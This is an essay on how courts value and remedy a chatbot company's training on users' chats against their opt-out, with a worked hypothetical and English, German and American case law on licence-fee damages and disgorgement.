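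Lin's results support the view that people value control over their data for its own sake, since they turned down money to keep answers from a company that could do nothing to them. The results also suggest that this value is usually a few dollars or less for ordinary demographic facts, far below the €100 German guide figure. Chats can include health worries, debts and quarrels, so the prices people put on demographic facts are a poor guide to what they would want for their chats.

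### Chatbot conversations

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Chats ranked above emails and social media posts, but below texts and phone calls. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health and 35% about their personal finances.

The researchers also asked whether people would give a chatbot access to their data in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is strong agreement, access to email averaged 25, access to search history 37, and access to past chats 61. People were therefore mildly willing to share past chats, although the paper's abstract describes a uniform refusal to share personal data. The question was about access rather than training. A chatbot with access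 to someone's past chats can give that person better answers, whereas most of the benefit of training goes to the company and to other users.

A second part of the survey comes closer. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation, and rated how appropriate the sharing was. The average rating was 38 out of 100. Ratings did not detectably differ between a hospital and a technology company as the recipient, or between training future AI models and fighting terrorism as the purpose. They were about four points lower when the scenario stated that nobody had told the user about the collection. Scenarios in which users were told but not asked for consent were rated no lower than those in which they were asked first.

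This is some evidence against the idea that people value control for its own sake, because it suggests that secrecy bothers them more than the lack of a choice. But four points is a small effect, and participants disliked most of the scenarios whatever the details. The scenarios also never described a person refusing and being overruled, which is what happened to the two million.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people made choices with real money at stake. Participants could use a personalised AI shopping assistant that increased their earnings but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. A comparison group faced a random surcharge with the same probability and cost, but no leak. When participants knew that the chance was 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the risk was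 a leak or a surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, far fewer used it if the risk was a leak than if it was a surcharge.

Participants then bid for a label that would reveal whether the next AI system handled data safely. Each person named the most they would pay, a computer drew a random price, and the person bought the label at that price if it was no higher than their bid, so bidding honestly was again the best strategy. On average, people bid more than the label was worth in expected earnings. This is evidence against the view that nobody will pay for privacy, although the sums were small and the label saved people money as well as protecting their data.

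Chatbot users rarely know how likely it is that their conversations will be used for training. King and colleagues found that developers' policies often use words such as "may" to describe training that the companies are actually doing. Judging by the shopping experiment, this vagueness could put some users off altogether. The setting in the chatbot example instead gave users false certainty, so they wrote things they might otherwise have left out.

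### Whether giving data away shows that people don't value it

People tell researchers that they care about privacy but then hand over their data for very little, a pattern known as the "privacy paradox". Some economists judge what people want by their actions rather than their words, and conclude that control over personal data is worth next to nothing.

Several experiments have found that people give up personal data for little in return. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied thousands of MIT students as they chose a digital wallet. Students gave up private data for convenience, small incentives, or reassurance that had no bearing on their privacy. A small incentive also sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Anagnostou and Lambrou describe a field experiment in which a shop sold similar DVDs at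 two prices, and almost every buyer gave personal details to save €1. When the prices were equal, buyers split about evenly, which is hard to explain if people object to giving such details at all. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007), in *When 25 Cents is too much*, found that most participants accepted small sums for their information.

People often don't know what they are giving away, and Citron and Solove's point about hidden practices inside companies is a version of this. But ignorance can't fully explain why people act against their stated privacy preferences, since students in the MIT experiment did so just as much when they had more information. In an online experiment, Svirsky (2018), *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, also found that neither ignorance nor a true lack of interest fully accounts for the inconsistency.

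Default settings are a better explanation. Whoever chooses the default in effect decides which of the two gift-card groups people start in. At MIT, the order in which wallets appeared on the screen affected which ones students adopted, often against their stated wishes. A user who leaves chatbot training on may be like the shoppers who started with the named card, 90% of whom kept it. But if training were off by default, many people would leave it off without caring much either way, and a company could fairly say that their refusal didn't prove a strong preference.

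Others reply that people lack alternatives. Gajavalli and colleagues describe the paradox as debunked, and argue that even people with strong concerns have to use services that require their data, because opting out of digital tools amounts to opting out of society. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what people would lose by refusing to use AI chatbots. The study used choice experiments to measure how much American adults would have to be paid to go without them for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 and the median $11.40.

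Someone who needs $124.50 to give up chatbots for a month will keep using them even if training on their chats bothers them as much as losing $50 a month would. Their continued use shows only that the service is worth more to them than the control they lose. For the median person, who needs only $11.40, continued use is better evidence that they place a low value on control. The evidence is stronger still where the company lets users opt out of training for free, because they can then refuse training and keep the chatbot. But many may not know they can opt out, and opting out doesn't show how much a person values control.

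Together, the replies refute the claim that control is worthless, because the same $2 can't be evidence both that half of shoppers value anonymity and that nine in ten don't. The replies don't establish a high value either. When researchers offer real money for ordinary personal facts, most people accept little and a minority demand much more.

### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

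Personal data can also be cheap because other people have already shared data that reveals some of the same information. A genetic test reveals something about the relatives of the person who took it, and one neighbour's shopping habits are a clue to another's. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show in *Too Much Data* that this can push prices close to zero even when people value their privacy highly.

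Their example has an online platform and two users, here called Anna and Ben. The platform would gain $1 from knowing everything relevant about either of them. Anna values her privacy at 50 cents. Ben's value can be any amount, and here it is $3. The two are similar, with a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.95 between the facts that the platform wants. Each person's data then reveals a share $\rho^2$, or about 90%, of what there is to know about the other. The deal unfolds as follows:

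1. Anna values her privacy at less than the platform would gain, so she is willing to sell for 50 cents.
2. Her data reveals 90% of what there is to know about Ben. He loses $2.70 worth of privacy, and nobody has asked him or paid him.
3. If Ben refuses to sell, he protects only the remaining 10%. His price is therefore $3 \times (1 - \rho^2)$, or 30 cents.
4. Ben's sale in turn reveals 90% about Anna. She also has only a tenth left to protect, so the platform can offer her 5 cents.

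The platform pays 35 cents for data worth $2 to it, while Anna and Ben lose privacy they valued at $3.50. The deal destroys $1.50 of value, even though each of them accepts a reasonable price given what the other does. An economist who looked only at the prices would conclude that Anna and Ben care little about their privacy.

The low prices depend on Anna and Ben each expecting the other to sell. If Anna were sure that Ben would refuse, she would not accept less than 50 cents. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are possible, the platform gets the one it prefers. That assumption seems reasonable for a company that already has data on millions of people, since a new user can safely assume that others have shared theirs.

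The waste also depends on Ben valuing his privacy at more than the platform gains. If he valued it at 80 cents, the deal would create more value than it destroyed, although the users would still receive only 13 cents for privacy they valued at $1.30. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan independently developed a related model. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, its users are all alike and it focuses on companies that use the data to set personalised prices.

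Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax tailored to each person's data would work in theory but is impractical, so they propose that an intermediary process the data before the platform gets it, removing the part that reveals information about other people.

The argument carries over to AI training only in part. Chats often mention relatives, colleagues and former partners, none of whom agreed to anything. A model trained on many people's chats may also become better at guessing facts about someone who refused, which makes that person's refusal less useful. But in the model of Anna and Ben, privacy depends on how much the platform knows. A user who wants a say over whether the company uses their words loses it only when the company uses them against their wishes, however much it has learned from others. Other people's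 sharing can therefore explain why people accept little money to give up secrecy, but it doesn't reduce the intrinsic value that Lin measured.

The market price is a poor way for a court to measure what people have lost. If Anna and Ben sued and a judge awarded them that price, they would get a tenth of what their privacy was worth to them.

### Pricing the chatbot users' control

Suppose a survey finds that the two million users would pay an average of $2 each to prevent the company from training on their chats, and would want $15 each to permit it. These figures are invented, like the others in the example, and the ratio between them is about half the one Winegar and Sunstein found.

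| Measure | Per user | Two million users |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay to prevent the use | $2 | $4 million |
| Company's profit from the chats | $5 | $10 million |
| Willingness to accept to permit the use | $15 | $30 million |
| German guide figure of €100, taking a euro as a dollar | $100 | $200 million |

By the first measure, training on the chats gains the company $6 million more than it costs the users, so an economist might call the use efficient. By the second, the users lose $20 million more than the company gains. Willingness to accept is the better measure here, because the company offered the users a choice and they made it. Even so, an award of $15 per user would not be enough to deter the company. With only a one-in-five chance of having to pay, its expected cost would be $6 million, which leaves it $4 million ahead.

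A particular user's loss may also be far from the $15 average. Suppose that 1.8 million users would each accept $3, and that the other 200,000, who have confided illnesses or affairs, would each want $123. The average is still $15, but awarding everyone $15 would give most users five times what they lost and the rest about an eighth.

If the company had asked first, it could have offered each user $3, obtained nine-tenths of the chats for $5.4 million, and left the other users alone. By training on all the chats, it imposed a loss of $24.6 million on the 200,000 people who would have refused.

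## The fee a company would have had to pay for permission

A company that uses people's data without asking saves the fee it might have had to pay for permission. Hypothetical-licence damages make the company pay that fee afterwards, even if the victim lost no money and felt no distress. English judges developed the method for land, goods and patents, and a case against Meta will test whether it also covers personal data.

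### The borrowed horse

Compensation normally puts victims back in the position they would have been in without the wrong. On that approach, someone who borrows a thing without permission and returns it undamaged owes nothing. In 1914 Lord Shaw, a judge in the House of Lords, gave an example of why this is unsatisfactory. The Court of Appeal quoted it in *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026). Someone takes an idle horse from a man who hires out horses, rides it without his permission, and returns it unharmed, saying the exercise did it good. Lord Shaw thought the rider should still pay for the hire.

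The fee is owed even if the owner had no use for the property. In 1900 the Earl of Halsbury remarked that someone who takes a chair from another person's room for a year can't reduce the damages by showing that the owner rarely sat in it. In Lord Shaw's case, the sellers of machines with a patented part had to pay for those sold in a territory where the patent's owner couldn't have traded, though the owner had lost no business there. Lord Shaw also thought that a court could estimate a fee if the owner had never sold permission to anyone.

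The fee also does not depend on whether the wrongdoer made money. *Respondent's Appeal Skeleton Argument* (Venkatesan and Simester, 2026), written by the claimant's barristers in the Meta case, gives an example. Hotel operators wrongly ejected the leaseholder of 30 apartments and used the apartments for 15½ years. The hotel ran at a loss, but the operators still had to pay the going rate for the rooms, just as a builder who hires a concrete mixer pays for it even on days when rain prevents its use. Disgorgement would have produced nothing, because the operators had no profit to hand over.

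The chatbot company is in much the same position as the rider. The two million users' chats were on its servers before training and are still there, unchanged. If a court treats control over chats like ownership of a horse, the company owes a fee.

### Rights that count as assets

English courts don't award a fee for every broken obligation. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), usually called *One Step*. A woman received £3.15 million for her half of a business that supported young people leaving care. She and a manager who left with her promised not to compete with the business or approach its clients for three years. Eight months later, a rival company she had already set up began trading in the same area, and in 2010 the pair sold it for £12.8 million.

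The original business asked for the fee it could have charged to release them from their promises. Two lower courts agreed, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a judge to work out the business's actual financial loss, which an accountant on its side had estimated at £3.4 million to £4.6 million.

Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, explained that a fee measures the loss only when the wrong deprives someone of a valuable asset, such as a right to control land, intellectual property or confidential information. A person who uses the asset without permission prevents its owner from charging for it, and so "takes something for nothing". By contrast, when someone breaks a promise not to compete with a business, the business can lose customers, and that loss shows up in its accounts. If the accounts show no loss, it is hard to see what else the business has lost.

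Lord Reed also described the imagined negotiation as merely a tool for valuing the asset. The court doesn't pretend that the parties met, and needn't believe that they would have reached a deal. An owner can therefore claim even if they would never have sold, or if the company proves that it would have refused to pay.

Control over chats looks much closer to control over confidential information than to a promise not to compete. So if the chatbot company's terms of service promised to honour the training setting, users might claim the fee for breach of contract. This route has an advantage over privacy claims because the company made the same promise to everyone.

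### From land to browsing histories

The UK Supreme Court first discussed the fee as a remedy for the mass collection of personal data in *Lloyd v Google*. Richard Lloyd's claim for a licence fee, like his main claim, failed because of the wording of the Data Protection Act 1998. But Lord Leggatt, with whom the other judges agreed, also discussed what would happen under a different legal claim, and those remarks now matter more for the licence fee than the decision itself.

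In *Lloyd v Google*, Lord Leggatt thought that a claim for misuse of private information on the same facts would "naturally lend itself" to damages based on a licence fee. The phone-hacking case *Gulati* had already shown that people can recover damages for losing control of such information. Browsing records are also plainly worth money, since Google had allegedly earned a lot by selling what it collected to advertisers.

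Some judges worried that people can't consistently call information private and also demand a price for it. Lord Leggatt answered that privacy protects a person's choice about who has access to their affairs. Some people happily sell stories about their private lives that others would be mortified to see in print, and courts should normally leave that choice to them. When a company takes private information to make money from it, he wrote, the law should not be "prissy" about awarding its commercial value.

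Lloyd proposed a standard fee for letting Google place a cookie on a phone, arguing that Google would have offered everyone the same price in advance. A cookie is a small file that lets a company recognise the same browser again. Lord Leggatt rejected that starting point because a court has to establish what use the defendant actually made of the asset and value that use. To avoid examining 4.4 million individual histories, Lloyd proposed to prove only that each person had received the cookie. Permission to place a cookie without collecting anything through it is worthless, so the fee would have been nil.

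The chatbot users would do better on this point, because the company trained on chats from all of them. They would still have trouble if a group claim limited each of them to what the least affected member could prove. Suppose the average fee is $1.50, the average user wrote 200 chats, and the lightest user wrote one. If the fee is proportional to the number of chats, the lightest user's fee is three-quarters of a cent, and paying that amount to all two million users would cost the company only $15,000.

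### The claim against Meta

Competition law offers a way around this problem, because the UK has a special procedure that allows opt-out class actions for competition claims. The tribunal can award a total for the whole class without working out each member's loss. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a legal academic, is using this procedure to sue Meta on behalf of more than 46 million people who used Facebook in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023.

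Her claim concerns "off-Facebook data", which covers what people do on Instagram and on other companies' websites and apps. Some of it is very sensitive. Venkatesan and Simester describe a user who clicked a link on a British police website to confidentially report a rape or sexual assault. Meta allegedly received the nature of the offence, the time of the click and a code for the user's Facebook account.

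Gormsen argues that Meta abused a dominant position by making people hand over this data as a condition of using Facebook and giving them nothing in return. Her evidence includes how Facebook behaved when it had stronger rivals. In 2007 it launched Beacon, which tracked users on other websites, but after a public outcry it let people opt out and then closed the service in 2009. In 2014, when she says it faced much less competition, it went back to using data from other websites for advertising.

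The Court of Appeal also recounts that many fewer iPhone users allowed tracking after Apple made apps ask for permission in April 2021, and that Facebook estimated the financial impact at around $10 billion. This is useful evidence for a licence fee because it suggests that the permission was worth a great deal to Facebook and that many people refused when asked.

Gormsen first asked for ordinary compensation, arguing that users had lost the payment Meta would have had to make for their data in a competitive market. Meta replied that it would never have paid, and pointed out that no online platform of its kind pays its users. This is a serious answer to a claim for ordinary compensation, which depends on what would really have happened. Gormsen therefore added a claim for a hypothetical licence fee, which does not depend on whether Meta would have paid. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, the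 specialist court hearing the case, allowed her to add it, and Meta appealed.

### Meta's four objections

Meta wanted the Court of Appeal to rule out the fee before trial, as a pure question of law that evidence could not affect. The judges thought the tribunal was right to wait, because they prefer to develop new law on facts a court has found rather than on assumptions. The evidence might also make it unnecessary to decide the question. Suppose Meta gave users 50 units of value for data that would have fetched 90 in a competitive market. Ordinary compensation would cover the users' loss of 40 units, and the imagined negotiation may add nothing.

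Meta's main argument was that two earlier Court of Appeal decisions together limited the fee to a fixed list of wrongs against property, such as trespass and patent infringement. In 1988 the court had refused a licence fee to a council after a rival trader infringed its right to hold a market, and in a 2008 case about a vitamin cartel it had treated that decision as binding. In the new case Lord Justice Green, with whom the other two judges agreed, found no such list. The judges in 1988 had openly considered extending the fee to new situations, and the claimants in the vitamin case had asked for the cartel's profits, not a licence fee. In *Gulati* and *One Step*, the courts had since accepted such awards outside property law.

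A related objection was that competition law protects markets, not property. Lord Justice Green replied that it also protects consumers, and that a dominant company can abuse its position by misusing property. He thought it at least strongly arguable that a tribunal could award a fee if the law's purpose required one. He warned that without such a remedy, the ban on abuse could lose much of its force as data becomes "a proxy for money".

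Finally, Meta argued that users had consented. Lord Justice Green found this unattractive, because the claim is that Meta obtained the consent unlawfully by giving people no real choice. Consent obtained that way is at least arguably void. The chatbot company couldn't make this argument, because its users had refused.

Gormsen mainly complains about an unfair price. In its *Skeleton Argument of the Appellants*, Meta objects that it makes no sense to imagine users selling permission to charge them an unfair price, and that no individual can waive a law that protects the public. Venkatesan and Simester reply that nobody is waiving anything, because the imagined negotiation only puts a value on control over the data. That reply works if the court values the use of the data. It also suggests that the licence fee and the fair price should come to much the same sum, so the main advantage of claiming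 the fee is that it defeats Meta's defence that it would never have paid.

Meta also warned of unpredictable results, giving the example of the toy company Cabo Concepts. In 2025, Cabo proved that a competitor had unlawfully kept its products out of shops, but it received nothing because it could not prove any financial loss. Cabo would probably not get a licence fee under Venkatesan and Simester's argument either, because they limit it to cases where the abuse consists of taking and using data or some other asset. Cabo's competitor blocked its sales without using anything that belonged to it.

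The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in July 2026, which means only that the claim is arguable. It did not decide whether Meta was dominant, whether it abused its position, whether a licence fee is available in competition cases, or how large one would be. The tribunal has scheduled a ten-week trial starting in October 2028. CRA, the consultancy supporting Gormsen's expert, overstates the result in *UK Court affirms inclusion of user damages in competition case* when it describes the judgment as confirmation that such damages can apply. The law firm Macfarlanes' *You can't take something for nothing* more accurately leaves the question to the trial.

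### Splitting the gain

Gormsen's expert, the economist Fiona Scott Morton, proposes to calculate the fee with the Nash bargaining model. Two sides can make a deal only if it leaves both better off than walking away, and the model predicts how they will divide the gain.

Let $V$ be the most the company would pay, $c$ the least the user would take, and $p$ the price. The company gains $V - p$ from a deal and the user gains $p - c$. If $b$ is the user's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, the model picks the price that makes the following product as large as possible:

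$$(p-c)^{b}\,(V-p)^{1-b}$$

The solution is

$$p = c + b(V - c)$$

The user receives the least they would take, plus a share $b$ of the surplus.

In the chatbot example, the chats are worth $5 per user to the company, but it could buy other data with the same effect for $3. It would therefore pay no more than $3 for permission, so $V = 3$. If users don't mind the training at all, $c = 0$, and an even split ($b = 0.5$) gives a fee of $1.50 each, or $3 million in total. Users who mind more get a higher price, up to the point where the company would rather buy data elsewhere:

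| Least the user would take | Fee with an even split | Two million users |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.50 | $3 million |
| $1 | $2 | $4 million |
| $3 | $3 | $6 million |
| $15 | No price suits both sides | No deal |

The fee depends heavily on the users' bargaining power, $b$, which nobody can observe. Users with $c = 0$ get 30 cents each if $b$ is 0.1 and $2.70 if it is 0.9. The company's expert and the users' expert could agree on every fact about the data and still propose fees that differ by a factor of nine.

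The fee also depends on who takes part in the negotiation. According to Meta, Gormsen's model has all UK Facebook users negotiating as a group with the company. If the chatbot company negotiated with its users one at a time, it would have little reason to pay any of them, because losing one person's data would not noticeably affect its AI model. Together, the two million users could withhold data that would cost $6 million to replace. Treating them as a group is fairer here, because the company overrode all their refusals together and benefited from all their data, but it gives them a bargaining position they would never have had in practice.

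### When no price would suit both sides

The last row of the table is the most awkward because the company and the average user would not agree on a price. The chatbot users in the example would want $15 on average, and the company would pay at most $3. The formula still gives $9, which is three times the company's maximum and well below what the average user would accept.

A court could award nothing because the parties would never have agreed. That would contradict the rule that an owner's unwillingness to sell does not defeat the claim, and it would give the least protection to the people who care most about their data. The court could instead award the full $15 per user, or $30 million in total. That may be a good estimate of what users lost, but nobody would have paid that much for permission, and a court that wants to compensate users for their loss can do so directly.

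A fee of $3 per person, or $6 million in total, fits the English cases best. Lord Leggatt described the measure as the economic value of the use, and the hotel operators had to pay the going rate. In the chatbot example, the going rate is the price of comparable data from people willing to sell it. If the court uses that rate, it also doesn't have to guess each side's bargaining power or ask two million people how much they mind.

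Gormsen's claim similarly relies on an imagined deal between a "reasonable and willing" buyer and sellers. But many chatbot users were not willing sellers. An award of $3 each fully compensates the 1.8 million who would have accepted that much. The 200,000 who would each have wanted $123 would receive $600,000 in total for a loss of $24.6 million. A licence fee is therefore a reasonable minimum, and people with sensitive chats would need to claim separately for the loss of control, as the victims in *Gulati* did. A court should then count the $3 towards their total, so that the company doesn't pay for the same loss twice.

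### How German and American courts handle the fee

German courts faced the problem of a person unwilling to sell permission as early as 1958, when the Bundesgerichtshof heard the case of a brewery owner and amateur show jumper. A company had used his photograph without permission to advertise a tonic that supposedly increased sexual potency. A lower court had awarded him a licence fee of 10,000 marks. The Bundesgerichtshof refused to base the award on a fee, because it would be demeaning to imply that he might have agreed to the advertisement for money. It let him keep the 10,000 marks as compensation for the harm to his personality.

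The court changed its position in a 2006 case about a car rental advertisement that showed a former finance minister. It said that someone whose image a company exploits can claim the usual fee whether or not they would have agreed. The politician still lost, because the advertisement was a satirical comment on his resignation and freedom of expression protected it. German and English law have therefore reached the same position by different routes.

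For copyright, patents and trade marks, German law lets the owner choose between three measures of damages: the profit the owner lost, the profit the infringer made, or a reasonable licence fee. If chatbot users had that choice, they would have no lost profit to claim. The company's profit comes to $5 per user and the fee to $3 at most. Users might still prefer the fee, because they would only need evidence of what similar permissions cost. To claim the company's profit, they would have to show how much of it came from their chats.

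The choice doesn't automatically extend to the GDPR. Awards under Article 82 are purely compensatory, so the infringer's profit is probably unavailable. The licence fee has a better chance, at least on the English view that it compensates for a loss. The Leipzig court came close to this approach when it looked at what personal data is worth to Meta, but it didn't try to estimate a fee.

American courts also award hypothetical licence fees in copyright cases, but they demand evidence of what such a licence would cost. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), a designer asked for $2.5 million after a clothing company used his eyewear in an advertisement without permission. A federal appeals court in New York held that he could claim a fair licence fee, but his best evidence was a $50 payment from a magazine for a similar photograph. In another case, a jury ordered the software company SAP to pay its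 competitor Oracle $1.3 billion for copying its programs, based on a hypothetical licence. The judge threw out the award as speculative because Oracle had never licensed its software to a competitor on such terms. In 2014 an appeals court agreed, and Oracle had to choose between $356.7 million and a new trial.

Some American courts have asked whether the victims could have sold their personal data. The "do not track" case against Google failed on this test. In *Brown v. Google*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2023 that users of Chrome's private browsing mode could go forward with their case. This was partly because Google had paid other people for records of their browsing, which was evidence of a market. The users settled before trial, and Google agreed to delete records and make other changes but not to pay the class.

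Lord Shaw would have found the American question odd, since the horse's owner doesn't have to show that he had a customer waiting. But it is sensible to require evidence of the amount. Meta's point that platforms don't pay their users can't defeat a claim for a hypothetical fee in England, but it does mean that courts have no market price to look up. Deals between AI developers and publishers would give some guidance on what text is worth for training, but little on what people would charge for their private conversations.

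### Whether damages turn a refusal into a sale

Two million people told the chatbot company not to train on their chats. If it does so anyway and a court orders it to pay them a reasonable fee, the company is in roughly the same position as if they had agreed. The objection is that such damages amount to a forced sale at a price set by a judge.

Venkatesan and Simester answer with the example of trespass. Someone who pays damages for crossing a field doesn't acquire a right to cross it again. The argument is convincing for fields and horses, because the owner gets the property back and can refuse the next request.

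The fee is a much less convincing remedy for AI training. The company can pay it and keep using the model, and engineers can't reliably remove the chats' influence without retraining. The fee in the example also reflects what the chats are worth over the model's whole lifetime, so users who accept it would find it hard to object to the model's continued use. In effect, they would have sold permission after refusing to.

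A court could avoid this by awarding a fee only for use up to the date of judgment and ordering the company to stop using the model. If it declined to make that order, it could award the value of future use instead. In *One Step*, Lord Reed acknowledged that refusing an order to stop has the same practical effect as making the victim permit the wrong. The court forces the sale when it lets the use continue, and the fee at least makes the company pay for it.

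Either way, the payment should cover only the model the company has already trained. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, so even users who had actually accepted a fee could have kept their chats out of later models. If a company paid damages for one model and then trained another on the same chats, it would get more than it could have obtained by asking, so it should owe users again.

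The price is also too low to make a company ask first. At the going rate of $3 each, permission to use the chats would cost the chatbot company $6 million. If it takes them without asking, it has a one-in-five chance of paying the same $6 million later, so its expected cost is $1.2 million. Some countries have added to the fee for this reason. Poland allowed copyright owners to claim twice the normal licence fee, and the CJEU held in 2017 that EU law permits this. Doubling the fee in the chatbot example would raise the expected cost to $2.4 million, still less than half the price of permission.

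## Making the company hand over its profits

If the chatbot company pays its users $6 million, the going rate for the permission it never had, it still keeps $4 million of the $10 million it earns from their chats. Disgorgement, which strips a wrongdoer of its whole profit, would take that $4 million too. English lawyers call this remedy an account of profits.

### Who can claim the profits

English judges order an account of profits fairly readily against people who exploit secrets. In 1988 the House of Lords made the *Sunday Times* give up what it had earned by printing an extract from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former MI5 officer. Judges are much more reluctant to order an account when someone has only broken a contract.

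The leading exception is *Attorney General v Blake* (2000). George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from prison, settled in Moscow and wrote his memoirs. He had promised his employers never to disclose what he learned in the service. By the time the book came out in 1990, its contents were no longer secret, and the government had lost no money. The House of Lords still let the government take the roughly £90,000 that the publisher had yet to pay him. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, said courts should do this only in exceptional cases, where the usual remedies are inadequate. He asked whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in stopping the defendant from profiting.

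In *Devenish Nutrition v Sanofi-Aventis* (2008), the vitamin cartel case that Meta later relied on, the Court of Appeal refused to award the cartel's profits to companies that had bought overpriced vitamins. The judges thought ordinary damages were adequate, even if the buyers had trouble proving them. Some buyers had probably passed the higher prices on to their own customers, so the cartel's profits would have given those buyers a windfall.

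In England, then, the chatbot users' best argument would be that their chats were confidential information. Breaking a promise about a privacy setting doesn't look much like Blake's breach of contract, and a claim for profits under data protection law would probably fail because Article 82 only provides compensation.

American law, at least in California, is more generous. In *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), users complained that Facebook had tracked them around the web after they logged out. Pages with a "Like" button sent the company a record of each visit, which it used to sell advertising. Facebook argued that the users had no right to sue because they had lost nothing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that California law entitles people to unjustly earned profits "even where an individual has not suffered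 a corresponding loss", and that this gives them enough of a stake to sue. Facebook settled for $90 million in 2022.

California courts generally follow the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars. It lets a claimant recover the net profit from "conscious interference" with a legally protected interest. Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied that rule to personal data in *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026). Because the interference must be conscious, a company that deliberately ignored the chatbot users' setting would owe its profits, while one whose setting failed because of a bug might not, at least until someone at the company noticed. Under the GDPR, both companies would owe the same compensation.

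Some American scholars want courts to usually base privacy awards on the company's gain. Lauren Scholz argues for this in *Privacy Remedies* (2019), and says a plausible claim to the gain should be enough to get a case heard. Bernard Chao, in *Privacy Losses as Wrongful Gains* (2021), explains how other claims can fail. Judges often treat privacy policies as notices rather than contracts, few customers have read them, and hardly anyone can show a financial loss. A claim to the company's gain avoids all three problems.

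The usual objection is that users get money they never lost, but that seems better than letting the company keep it. A more serious problem is that the company's profit can be smaller than the users' loss. The chatbot users would have wanted $30 million in total to permit the training, three times what the company earns from it, so receiving all of its profit would still leave them $20 million short.

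### The switch in *Rodriguez v. Google*

The case that has most fully tested a claim to profits from personal data so far closely resembles the chatbot example. Many apps contain Google code that reports how people use them. Claims Journal's *Jury Rules Google Must Pay $425 Million in Class Action Over Privacy* (2025) lists Uber, Venmo and Instagram among them. Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued Google in July 2020, alleging that it kept collecting data about their use of other companies' apps after they had switched off a Google account setting called Web & App Activity.

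Google replied that it stored this data under pseudonyms, apart from people's accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025) reports that Google's defence at trial cited the "Are You Sure?" screen shown to users who turned the switch off, which linked to an explanation of what Google would still collect. The company's lawyer also told jurors that nobody had leaked, shared or sold anything. The plaintiffs produced a survey, commissioned by Google, in which people expected the switch to stop Google saving their activity, and an email in which a Google employee called the wording "very deceptive".

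In September 2025 the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy under California's constitution and for "intrusion upon seclusion", the American tort of offensively prying into someone's private affairs. It found no breach of California's computer-access statute. It awarded $425,651,947 in compensation and no punitive damages. The foreperson told the lawyers afterwards that the average user is "probably a skimmer" and that the wording should have been more obvious.

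Google then asked Seeborg to break up the class because different people had used different apps. Rodriguez had testified that data from the app of the retailer Target was no big deal, while data from an app for managing sleep apnoea was highly private. The English claims in *Lloyd* and *Prismall* failed because of this kind of variation. Seeborg refused, because the users' main complaint was that Google had collected data after saying it would not, and it had told everyone the same thing. The chatbot users could make the same argument, since the false setting misled people who asked for a pancake recipe as much as people who described an illness.

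### What the award comes to for each person

Michael Lasinski, the plaintiffs' damages expert, began with a research panel whose members received at least $3 a month for letting Google monitor their activity. He treated that payment as the amount a person would need to give up the choice to keep their app activity private. This is a measure of willingness to accept that comes from a real market instead of a survey, but people who join such panels presumably mind monitoring less than people who look for a privacy switch.

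Lasinski counted the $3 only once per device. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motions in Limine* (2025) gives his totals as $266 million for Android devices and $256 million for others. Seeborg let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue for counting more months, and they asked the jury for $31.15 billion, which is about $179 per device, or about 60 months at $3. The jury's award was 82% of Lasinski's one-month figure.

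News reports differ on how many people and devices the case covered. Claims Journal gives 98 million users and 174 million devices, as does Reuters' *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties*. An Associated Press story in Fortune has 98 million smartphones and about $4 for each. Lasinski's arithmetic settles it, since $522 million at $3 a device makes 174 million devices. The 98 million are people, many of whom owned more than one device. (An earlier version of his calculation, in the same court's *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2024), came to $486 million because it stopped in December 2022.)

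| | Total | Per user (98 million) | Per device (174 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $425.65 million | $4.34 | $2.45 |
| Profits the plaintiffs later claimed | $2.36 billion | $24.08 | $13.56 |
| Damages they asked the jury for | $31.15 billion | $318 | $179 |

These sums are before lawyers' fees of $146.8 million (Law360, *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*). Google still owes far more in total than it would if a few thousand people had sued separately for the German guide figure of €100.

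### Why the judge refused the profits

The jury had also advised against disgorgement. In American law, disgorgement can be an "equitable" remedy, which judges grant at their discretion, or a "legal" one, which juries decide. Before the trial, the plaintiffs wanted the jury to decide and Google wanted the judge to. After the jury's advice, each side took the other's position. Judge Seeborg held that the remedy was equitable here, so he was free to depart from that advice. In January 2026 he still rejected the $2.36 billion claim, for two independent reasons.

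One reason was that the plaintiffs already had an adequate remedy. A federal court can grant an equitable remedy only where damages are inadequate. The plaintiffs said they were inadequate because Google had made much more than $425 million. Seeborg replied that, by this argument, damages above $2.36 billion would have been adequate. He concluded that the plaintiffs' only objection was that the jury had awarded less than they hoped, and he refused to give them "a second bite at the apple".

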